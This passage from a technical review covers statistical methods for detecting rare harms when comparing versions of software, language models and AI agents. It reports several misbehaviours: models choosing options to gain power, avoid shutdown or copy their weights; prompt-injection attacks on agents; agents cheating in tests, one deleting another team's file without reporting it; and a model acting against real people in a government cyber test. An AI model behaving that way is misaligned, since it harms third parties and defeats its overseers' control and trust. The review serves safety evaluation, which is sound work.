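The choice of density estimate can determine whether a change is statistically significant. In a Snap experiment described in *CONQ*, the p-value for a change in the median ranged from about 10⁻³⁴ to 0.35, depending on how wide a window around the quantile the analyst used. Snap's method avoids estimating the density by dividing users into 100 groups, resampling the groups 200 times, and measuring how much the share of events below each value varies. If 90% of events take less than 800 milliseconds, give or take 0.2 percentage points, the interval for the 90th percentile runs from the 89.8th to the 90.2nd percentile of the sample.

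This method gives effects at every percentile from the 20th to the 99th. In one experiment, a performance metric got worse between the 20th and 80th percentiles but improved above about the 90th. A breakdown by device showed that performance mostly fell on high-end devices and rose on low-end ones. An average would have combined both effects into one number, and a test at the median alone would have counted against a change that helped the users with the worst performance.

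Snap also ran 54 A/A comparisons on 15 metrics, or 810 tests at each quantile level. With a correction meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries at 5%, there were no false positives at the median or the 90th percentile and two at the 95th. With the target relaxed to 20%, there were still none at the median but eight at the 95th percentile. False positives were rare but more common towards the tail, and Snap did not test higher percentiles.

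### Netflix's canary tests

LinkedIn's and Snap's methods are designed to analyze an experiment once, at the end. Netflix wants to detect a regression within seconds. Before a general release, it runs a canary test, in which a small random group of users gets the new version while a control group keeps the old one. If the new version performs worse, Netflix blocks the release.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) argue in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that comparing averages is too narrow a way to detect regressions. One of Netflix's main metrics is play delay, the time between pressing play and the video starting. An extra half-second matters more to viewers who already wait a long time than to those whose videos start almost at once. Developers may disagree about how much more it matters, but they agree that a longer delay is never better.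 This agreement justifies testing for first-order stochastic dominance, with an alarm if the new version's delays are longer at any quantile level.

The test puts a confidence band around each version's distribution, using Howard and Ramdas' method so that developers can check the results as often as they like. If the two bands separate anywhere, the test raises an alarm. If the data rule out any gap larger than a tolerance the developer has chosen, the test ends without an alarm.

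One canary test raised an alarm after about 65 seconds. By 100 seconds, the estimated increase in play delay was between 11 and 255 milliseconds at the median and between 51 and 635 milliseconds at the 75th percentile. In another test, a bug stopped videos from playing on some devices. A video that never starts has no play delay, so Netflix compared the times between successful starts, and the alarm came after 11 seconds. Netflix's older tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. Lindon and colleagues chose these two successes as illustrations, so the cases don't show how many regressions the test misses.

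The older tests were valid only when run once per experiment, but developers had been running them repeatedly. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons of identical versions, testing after every new pair of observations up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while the new test raised none.

Testing every quantile at once makes the test insensitive to rare failures. The band is equally wide at every quantile level, so detection depends on how many observations a regression moves, not how far it moves them. With the formula Netflix uses, at the 5% significance level, a regression that pushes 10% of observations past some value separates the bands after about 3,200 observations per version. Detecting a rise in harm rate from 1% to 2% takes about 330,000 runs per version, compared with 1,800 for the fixed-size comparison of rates in the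 previous section.

The test can also miss an increase in rare harms that is smaller than its tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point, it would usually end without an alarm if an update raised the rate of severe harm from 0.1% to 0.5%.

### Counting failures instead

Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, provide a test better suited to rare yes-or-no failures. If half of the users get each version and both versions are equally prone to errors, the next error is equally likely to come from either one, however busy the service is. The test therefore checks whether errors split between the versions like tosses of a fair coin.

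The simplest version of the test compares a fair coin with one whose bias could equally well be anything. If k of the first n errors come from the new version, the odds against the fair coin are:

odds = 2ⁿ / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of n. If the developer raises an alarm as soon as the odds reach 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

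The alarm goes off when the odds reach 20. If the first eight errors all come from the new version, the odds are already 28. If the new version doubles the error rate, it will produce about two-thirds of the errors, and the odds will reach 20 at about 60 errors to 30. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, this takes about 30,000 runs of each version. A fixed-size test needs only about 18,500, but the results can be checked only once. Netflix's distribution test would need about 34 million.

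Lindon and Malek report that their test took less than a second to detect a bug affecting about 60% of devices at a streaming company. *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* describes a similar way to monitor adverse events such as crashes and support calls, with continuously updated bounds on each version's event rate and on the difference between them.

The coin-toss reasoning assumes independent errors, so it fails if one user's broken app sends 50 of them. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* describes a related problem, in which standard sequential tests can raise too many false alarms when users contribute several observations each. A simple fix is to count only each user's first error. For graded harms, a developer could count the users who had at least one run above a fixed harm score.

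### Live tests of AI agents

Little of this evidence comes from the part of the distribution where severe harms lie. Didi's results stop at the 90th percentile, also the highest level LinkedIn tested, and Netflix's published intervals cover the median and the 75th percentile. Income and delays also vary continuously, and companies see them immediately. But an agent's harm score is usually 0, and some harms, such as a leaked password, may come to light only weeks after the run.

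Quantile tests should transfer well to an agent's running time or cost, which are continuous and easy to record. The count test suits severe harms better, but it still exposes users to them. At a split of 60 to 30, the new version has severely harmed 60 users, about 30 more than the old version would have. If the harm is rarer, the test takes more runs, but the number of people harmed before the alarm stays about the same.

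Small canary releases also take a long time to detect rare harms. Even LinkedIn, with millions of daily visitors, often needs more users than the early stages of a release provide. *SQR* (2018) explains that 60% of LinkedIn's experiments take effect for fewer than a tenth of active users, and that some metrics vary widely.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends testing a changed prompt on 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. For an agent that does 20,000 runs a day, that is 1,000 to 4,000 runs with the new prompt. If the change doubled the rate of severe harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, we would expect two to eight harmful runs instead of one to four, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance.

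Recent proposals for releasing AI systems in stages include canary releases, but no published release appears to have compared agents by quantiles of harm. The protocol in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* relies on latency, error rates and user feedback. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) uses the 95th percentile for response time but a pass rate for policy compliance. One of its test regressions removed key safety constraints, which lowered the pass rate by 93 to 97 percentage points. Sixty cases per dataset were enough to detect that drop, but would be far too few to detect a tail-risk regression.

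*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) comes closer to a distribution test by suggesting automatic rollback when the distribution of an agent's tool calls looks abnormal. Monitoring that distribution could show that an agent has started deleting files more often, but not whether the deletions were harmful.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that research on canary releases concerns software judged by engagement or system metrics, and that there is little formal work on using them for models when the data keep shifting. A concurrent control group helps because a shift in users' requests affects both versions. There is no such group after a full release, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour can then change because of the prompts, tools or users, as well as the model.

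A/A checks also seem to be less common for AI models than for apps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls an analysis of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the closest published counterpart to its own check. In that analysis, the models' answers differed from their earlier ones 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when the questions were repeated. A developer needs to know this background rate before attributing a difference to an update.

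The main argument for live tests is that they use real requests. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) argues that a fix can do well on a prepared test set and still fail on the long tail of real documents, and that only a live experiment will catch such failures. But a canary release detects only the problems the company measures, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic update.

Developers can sometimes test a new version on real requests without exposing users to it. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a release process in which shadow traffic comes before the canary. The new version receives copies of live requests, and the company records its outputs without returning them to users. With an agent, the developer would also have to block or simulate its actions, because a copied request to delete a file could still delete it. Long conversations are harder to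 shadow, since the user's next message responds to the old version and may make no sense as a reply to the new one. For single-request tasks, though, shadow runs could supply thousands of realistic cases before any user gets the new version, provided that a grader can recognise harms without user reports.

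## Experiments on rare harmful outputs of language models

Testing a model that answers one question at a time costs far less than testing an agent. Testers can ask the model the same question thousands of times without showing any user the answers, so researchers know more about rare harm in single answers than in long agent runs.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse. The requests used no tricks to get around this training. For each request, the researchers took one greedy answer, in which the model picks the most likely token at every step, and 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A grading model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

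| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe, as each gave five harmful answers. When answers were randomly sampled, Llama responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per request.

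A request's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that one randomly sampled answer to it is harmful. The chance of at least one harmful answer in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With one sample per request, the share of requests that get a harmful answer estimates the average p. With 10,000 samples per request, it is roughly the share of requests whose p exceeds one in 10,000. The reversal therefore suggests that Qwen has more requests with a high p, while Llama has more with a p that is low but not negligible.

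That doesn't make Llama the more harmful model in ordinary use. Suppose an old version gives harmful answers half the time to 2% of requests and never to the rest, while a new version gives harmful answers one time in a thousand to 80% of requests and never to the rest. If users make each request once, 1% of the old version's answers are harmful, compared with 0.08% of the new version's. But someone who can repeat a request indefinitely will eventually get a harmful answer to 2% of requests from the old version and 80% from the new one. With 26 or more samples per request, the new version gives at least one harmful answer to more requests than the old one does.

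An A/B comparison with one random answer per request therefore estimates the right quantity if the developer cares about the total number of harmful answers, but the estimate is noisy. Five harmful answers in 313 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 3.7%, so the comparison could easily miss a doubling. It also can't show how a version holds up against persistent users, which requires many samples of each request. A greedy answer is worse for both purposes because it leaves out every harmful answer that involves picking a less likely token.

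Drawing 10,000 samples per request also magnifies the effect of the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000, 63% of requests will get at least one false alarm. The result for Olmo-3-7B limits the false-alarm rate on that model's refusals to about one in 50,000, because that rate alone would account for the whole 17.9%. But models word their refusals differently, and the grader may make more mistakes on some than on others, so part of the gap between Llama and Qwen could come from the grader.

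### Models with similar averages

The crossing of Llama and Qwen is one case in which a tail comparison adds something to an average. Abhishek and colleagues looked for such cases among their 11 models, though ranking by CVaR instead of the mean changed the order of only two. Their graders rated each answer from 0 to 1 on bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. The harm score adds these up on a scale that rises steeply near 1:

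L = −[log(1 − bias) + log(1 − unfairness) + log(1 − ethics) + log(1 − unreliability)]

An answer rated 0.5 on all four scores 2.8, while an answer rated 0.9 on one and 0 on the others scores 2.3.

The reported scores don't support the researchers' conclusion that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. They contrast Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a tail average of 1.69, with DeepSeek-Chat, at 5.74, but the two models' means also differ widely, at 0.16 and 1.30. Six pairs of models have means within 10% of each other, and the tail averages within those pairs differ by at most 13%. Across all 11 models, the mean separates the models more than the tail average does. The highest mean is 14 times the lowest, while the highest tail average is only 5 times the lowest.

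The experiment also couldn't have detected small differences in the tail. The worst 5% of 901 prompts is about 45 prompts, each answered once. When Abhishek and colleagues resampled the prompts, they could tell apart 80% of the pairs of models, and most of the other pairs were neighbours in the ranking. Two successive versions of one agent would probably be neighbours too. Two of the three graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked safest. However, the researchers found that the ranking was stable when they left graders out.

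The choice of prompt explained 26% of the variation in harm scores and the choice of model only 14%. This is another reason for a release screen to run both versions on the same prompts.

### Estimating a small probability with fewer samples

For a request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, a thousand plain samples will usually contain no harmful answer. Angell and colleagues get around this by importance sampling, which reweights answers much as a developer can reweight old logs. The answers come from a proposal model, a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. With k answers x₁, …, xₖ from the proposal, the estimated probability under the original, or target, model is:

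p̂ = (1/k) × sum over i of [P_target(xᵢ) / P_proposal(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

The fraction is the answer's weight, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the grader finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the proposal answers harmfully 20% of the time, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the proposal as from the target. Then 500 samples contain about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate is about 0.2 / 2,000, or one in 10,000.

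In practice the weights are uneven, because the proposal overproduces some harmful answers and underproduces others. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the cost of this. If a share r of the proposal's answers are harmful, the variance of p̂ as a fraction of p² is:

(1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

D is 0 if the proposal's harmful answers come in the same proportions as the target's, and grows as the proportions diverge. In the example, D is 0, so 500 samples give a standard error of about 9%. If D were 99, the standard error would be about 100%.

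Angell and colleagues report that their method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. If the reduction is 20-fold, 500 samples give the same precision as 10,000 plain ones. But at that probability, 10,000 plain samples contain only one harmful answer on average, so the standard error is about as large as the probability itself. The method gives the order of magnitude, which is much more than a tester could learn from 500 plain samples, but it won't show whether an update has doubled the probability.

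The 10,000 plain samples used to check the method have the same limitation. If ten of the 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.05% to 0.18%, so even a reference value of one in 1,000 could be wrong by almost a factor of two.

The method requires the probability of every token under both models, access to the target's internals to build the proposal, and a reliable grader. A company that trains its own models can meet the first two requirements, but one that builds an agent on someone else's model through an online service usually can't and would have to rely on plain sampling.

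Importance sampling also worked for milder failures. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, both on 20 leading questions designed to invite flattery and on 20 designed to invite invented facts. It helped more with flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

Angell and colleagues also measured how much wording matters. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. The lower estimate is very rough because it comes from only 1,000 samples, but the difference is far too large to be noise. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore test many wordings, because even a precise estimate for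 one wording is a poor guide to the risk from another.

### From tested queries to untested ones

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small test how likely the worst query in a large deployment is to produce a harmful output. They use quantiles, across queries, of the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a given query produces the harmful output. Because this probability can take any value between 0 and 1, rather than only yes or no, its quantiles can rise even when failures are too rare to appear in the test.

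Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. A test with 1,000 queries gives some information about Q(1,000), but a deployment with 100,000 queries depends on Q(100,000). To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues first convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, when ψ is high. The Gumbel-tail method, named after a standard distribution for maxima, fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a, which the method converts back into a probability.

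Because the fitted line is straight, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the line gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ for the one-in-100 query and 10⁻⁴ for the one-in-1,000 query. Then −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Repeating that reduction gives 2.67 for the one-in-10,000 query and 1.78 for the one-in-100,000 query, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. Small errors grow as the forecast extends further. If the one-in-1,000 probability were half as high, the last forecast would fall from 1.7% to 0.6%.

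In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a separate model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They tested two Claude models and their base versions, calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence in response to each query. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

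The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average forecast was off by a factor of only 1.5. Those queries seem to have had much higher elicitation probabilities, which leave less room for large errors because no probability can exceed 1.

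They also tested forecasts of misaligned actions. They generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that adapt a model to a job) for assistants with various personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. Each assistant then answered two-option multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power, keep it from being shut down or copy its weights elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance of choosing that option.

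When no system prompt in the test had pushed this chance above 50%, forecasts of the highest chance in deployment were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Forecasts of how many system prompts would push it above 50% were off by a factor of about 11. These results are weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools because, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, a model's choice between two written options may not reflect its behaviour in open-ended situations.

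Real prompts have been harder to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* applied the method to the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word, using prompts from real conversations marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The method assumes that the tail stays straight well beyond the test data, and that the test contains the kinds of query that will turn out worst. If a rare kind of query is missing, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and extending the line through them gives no information about the missing kind.

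Angell and colleagues made more successful forecasts from their own estimates, but on an easier problem. They randomly split their 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. Each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request would have had versions in both parts.

### Whether these methods could detect a doubling

The Gumbel-tail forecasts are too rough to detect an update that doubles the frequency of a severe harm. Jones and colleagues used them to predict which of two query-writing models would find the more dangerous query for a given computing budget, though they did not compare versions of a model. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, while always giving the more common answer would have been right in 54%. Even when the true probabilities differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right only 79% of the time.

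Running both versions on the same queries might improve on this, because some of the errors would cancel. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* separates chance variation in the highest test scores from errors caused by the shape of the tail. If the same queries are the worst for both versions, much of the chance variation will be common to both forecasts and will cancel. But an update can change the tail's shape, and the resulting error will not cancel. Nobody seems to have tested such a paired forecast.

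Importance sampling is more promising, because its estimates are right on average and get more precise with more samples. Detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% takes about 185,000 plain samples of each version. If the 10- to 20-fold reduction in samples still holds at that precision, the same test would take 9,000 to 19,000 reweighted samples of each version. A developer could run that many for a single request with short answers.

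Later tests cast doubt on whether the saving is dependable. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compared the method with their own, which needs no proposal. Their method starts many answers at once and pauses them at several points. At each pause, it copies the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards harm and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that the estimate stays right on average. For example, if 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look dangerous, it might replace them with 500 copies that together still count for 1% of the total.

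They tested both methods on a very small story-writing model, using 14,336 samples for each estimate of the probability of a toxic continuation, which was about one in 80,000. The best version of their method still needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, and its estimates had a standard deviation 1.6 times the probability. Estimates from Angell and colleagues' method varied more than plain-sampling estimates would be expected to, so that method saved no samples in this test. At these rates, detecting a doubling of the probability would take about 1.5 million samples per version with plain sampling, or 690,000 with the new method.

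The new method was tested on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. Its average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But two of the three harms occurred in 2.6% and 3.8% of answers, so there was little need for anything more elaborate than plain sampling. At a rate of 2.6%, 1,024 plain samples contain about 27 harmful answers and give a relative standard error of 19%.

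An update can also introduce a new kind of harm that the proposal rarely produces. As with old logs, the estimate will usually be too low, and the weights may not reveal the error. An experiment by Liu, Didier and colleagues suggests how large this error can be. They prepared each method for one definition of toxicity, then reused its samples for a broader definition. Angell and colleagues' method underestimated the new probability by 58%, enough to make a version twice as harmful look safer than before. The method without a proposal was off by 1% to 14%. A developer who uses proposals should therefore build a new one for each version and set aside some plain samples to look for harms that neither version's proposal produces.

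Yang and colleagues report much larger reductions in computation for much rarer events. They trained the proposal to produce the event, and for events with probabilities below one in ten million, they needed less than 1/800 of the computation of plain sampling, including the training. But the events were particular words in outputs of at most 50 tokens from two small models. They usually required 95% of estimates to be accurate to within a factor of ten, and the strictest requirement in their averaged results was a factor of about three, which is still too imprecise to detect a doubling.

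### From single answers to an agent's run

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy", and researchers have yet to apply most of the field's methods to agents. Angell and colleagues sketch an untested extension to conversations that multiplies the ratio of the two models' probabilities over every turn. User and tool replies cancel out because, given the same conversation so far, they are equally likely under both models. The model's own words, including any private reasoning, remain in the calculation, so the resulting weights become as unstable over a long run as they do when a developer reweights old logs.

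Agents can also cause the same harm in many ways, which makes a proposal harder to build. Yang and colleagues' method reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 2,090 when they looked for three particular words in a fixed order, but by a factor of at most 196 when the words could come in any order.

Forecasting elicitation probabilities for an agent would require many runs, since measuring them by running 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 runs. Even then, a task that leads to harm once in 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of showing no harm in its 100 runs, which leaves no harmful runs to extrapolate from. A graded harm score could help if near misses score higher than safe runs.

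*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* includes a simple experiment of this kind, which its authors believe is the first use of such forecasts outside language-model behaviour. A small neural network had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. The score for each layout was the agent's expected regret, or how far its total reward was expected to fall short of the best possible. This score accumulates over a whole task, as it would in a test of agent runs.

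About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. A test of 96 layouts had an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 would include about three, so the forecasts were usually too low. The researchers then trained the agent to make its worst cases easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error 14-fold and also lowered its worst regret. That training needed many examples of the rare layouts, and a developer who has them can simply put more of them in the test.

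For now, the single-answer methods seem best suited to one dangerous decision within a run. For example, a tester could save an agent's state just after a user asks it to free up disk space, then estimate the probability that each version's next action deletes something important. The action is short, so the weights stay manageable, and the tester can block it before it does damage. This estimate leaves out how often each version gets into that situation. If an update halves the chance of a harmful deletion at that point but makes the agent reach it four times as often, the agent will delete important files twice as often as before.

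## Tests that compare agent versions in simulated tasks

In a simulated task, an agent works from start to finish with fake files, customers and payments, so the test can show both how often the agent faces a dangerous decision and what it does then. But most published tests of this kind record only whether each run succeeded or whether the agent misbehaved, and then compare the rates.

### AgentAssay and its third verdict

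*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a tool for checking whether an agent has got worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model. An evaluator marks each run's final output as acceptable or not, and the tool calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate. The version passes if the whole interval is above a chosen threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". With a threshold of 85%, a version with acceptable output in 90% of its runs gets an inconclusive verdict after 100 runs and passes after 200.

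When comparing two versions, the tool fails the new one if the drop in its pass rate is statistically significant and at least a set minimum (ten percentage points in the paper's examples). The new version passes if the drop is not significant and the test had enough runs to detect a drop of the minimum size. All other results are inconclusive, so a version can't pass just because the test was small.

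However, the rule is less sensitive than stated in Bhardwaj's theorem. If the true drop is exactly ten points, the observed drop will be smaller about half the time, so the version will fail only about half the time instead of the intended 90%. The proof accounts for the significance requirement but not for the minimum drop. With a ten-point minimum, an update that raised the rate of severe harm from 0.1% to 5% would almost never fail, however large the test.

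To save runs, Bhardwaj uses a sequential test to choose between two possible pass rates, such as 90% and 80%. Each pass adds 0.12 to the evidence for 90%, and each failure adds 0.69 to the evidence for 80%. The test stops when the evidence for 90% leads by 2.25, which takes 20 passes if there are no failures, or when the evidence for 80% leads by 2.89. These thresholds limit the chance of failing an agent with a 90% pass rate to about 5%, and the chance of passing one with an 80% pass rate to about 10%.

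In experiments with four models, this test stopped after 22 runs, compared with 100 for a test of fixed size. It always stopped at 22 because every run passed, so the 78% reduction in runs shows only how quickly the test clears an agent that never fails. Twenty-two clean runs rule out failure rates above about 13%. Version B from the first section, which does severe harm in 2% of runs, would produce 22 clean runs 64% of the time. To distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, the same test would need at least 2,250 runs to pass a version, even if all of them were clean, and about 6,500 on average if the true rate was 0.1%.

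Since the pass rate never changed, Bhardwaj also summarised each run in 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, whether it hit an error and how much it cost. A statistical test then compared the two versions' average summaries. The test detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time with about 20 runs, according to the results table, though the text also gives a figure of 79%.

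AgentAssay therefore measures success rates and average behaviour, not tails. If an update makes an agent delete live data in 0.5% of runs, the agent's average use of the deletion tool barely changes. AgentAssay could instead flag a harmless change, such as longer answers. The summaries could still show a developer which tools an update affects, and therefore where to look for rare harm.

The paper's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing recorded runs instead of new ones. This saving can't apply to a release decision, because a new version has no recorded runs. As Bhardwaj notes, only the old version's results can come from the archive, which halves the cost of the comparison.

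Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15. At that price, the 18,500 runs per version needed to detect a doubling from 0.1% would cost about $90,000 to $280,000. The experiments themselves cost only $227 for 7,605 runs, but their tasks were very short for an agent, averaging 106 to 561 tokens per run depending on the model.

### What repeated runs don't solve

Repeating a task many times shows how much an agent's behaviour varies, but not why. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reviews agent testing and finds no comprehensive framework for managing non-determinism across prompts, models, tools, memory and outside services. When an agent fails once, developers may be unable to tell a defect from bad luck or a temporary fault in the environment.

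Two of the missing tools that Huo and colleagues list are directly relevant to a release screen. The first would let developers make assertions about the distribution of results over repeated runs, instead of about a single result. A limit on how much the CVaR may rise would be one such assertion. The second would replay a recorded run faithfully enough to reproduce its failure. Without it, a developer who finds one disastrous run in 10,000 may need thousands more runs to see whether a fix has worked.

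There is also no accepted measure of when a set of test tasks is broad enough. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered matters such as security, performance and resilience. Running such a test suite more often would make its results more precise but reveal little about the areas that few of its tests cover.

### Step costs and run totals in Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety

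*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the tail of an agent's runs. It describes a filter that monitors a running agent and blocks steps that look too risky. The filter has most of the parts needed to compare agent versions, but the paper doesn't include such a comparison.

The filter first gives each step a risk score. Rules sort the step into one of four risk levels, using words such as "read" or "delete" in the tool's name and the details of the request. The levels have base scores of 0.5, 2, 6 and 12. The rules multiply the base score by 0.8 if the step only reads and by up to 2.2 if it is irreversible, with further multipliers for contact with outsiders and for personal data. A plain read scores 0.4, an ordinary deletion about 13, and an irreversible transfer of personal data to an outsider up to about 120. A language model also rates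 the step, and the filter combines that rating with the rule-based score.

The costs of a run add up to a total, C. Pan and colleagues define the tail risk as a spectral measure of that total:

tail risk = weighted average of the quantiles of C at levels u from 0.95 to 1, with weights proportional to eᵘ

The weight at the top of this range is only 5% higher than at the bottom, so the measure is almost the same as the CVaR at 95%. Removing the weights should therefore change the measure by only a few per cent, but in the paper's experiment it raised the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 40% to 68%. The experiment probably changed something else as well.

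Before each step, the filter samples 200 possible outcomes, applies the spectral measure to the cost of that step alone, and compares the result with what remains of a budget of 20. If the result is too high, the filter rejects the step and tries another action. It doesn't calculate the tail risk of the total cost while the agent is working.

| Part of the method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Harm cost | One step |
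| Tail risk as defined | The total over a run |
| Check before each step | The tail of the next step's cost, against a budget reduced by the costs so far |
| Published tail curves | Costs of single steps |

An agent can pass the check at every step and still exceed the budget for tail risk over the whole run. Suppose each of 20 steps has a 0.9% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. The worst 5% of outcomes at any step average a loss of 18, within the budget, so even a perfectly accurate check would let each step through until one went wrong. But about 17% of runs would include a loss of 100, so the worst 5% of runs would all lose 100, five times the budget.

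Pan and colleagues present curves as evidence of a smaller tail, but these curves also use the harm scores of single steps. Like the per-step quantiles in the earlier 20-step example, they show how often high-scoring steps occur but not whether those steps fall in the same runs. The same scorer also decides which steps to block and scores the ones that remain, so blocking high-scoring steps will leave fewer high scores whether or not the scores reflect real harm.

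The benchmark results are better evidence, because they count attacks that succeeded. Most of the attacks are prompt injections, in which an attacker puts instructions into what the agent reads. Averaged over four models on one benchmark, the filter cut the success rate from 77% to 45% when the instructions were in the user's request and from 49% to 30% when they were in material from a tool. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same, but the filter more than doubled the computing time. When Pan and colleagues replaced the tail measure with an average, attacks succeeded more often on all four models, which supports using the tail to decide which steps to block. But we can learn little from these results about detecting rare harm, because attacks that succeed a third or half of the time are not rare.

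### Comparisons of cheating and of an attack

Two recent projects compare models on conduct that a developer would want a release screen to catch. Both report how often it happens.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

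The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. That makes at least 125 runs per model, and probably more, since some scenarios must have several variants to produce a rate such as GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1%. A test of this size can reveal large differences, such as the one between Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which cheated in 18.6% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0%. About 125 independent runs of each model would usually be enough to detect that gap, but more are needed here because runs of the same scenario are not independent. Telling GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% from GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% would take about 13,000 runs of each.

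The tracker could help a developer indirectly. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that minor cheating is a warning about how a model will behave when more is at stake. If that view is right, a developer could monitor minor cheating, which is common, instead of severe harm, which is rare. But an update could reduce minor cheating without reducing severe harm, so the developer would need to check the link for each new version.

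The other comparison began with an accident during a test in July 2026, when the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs and found actions against real people or organisations in ten of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%). The other models together had one such run in 79.

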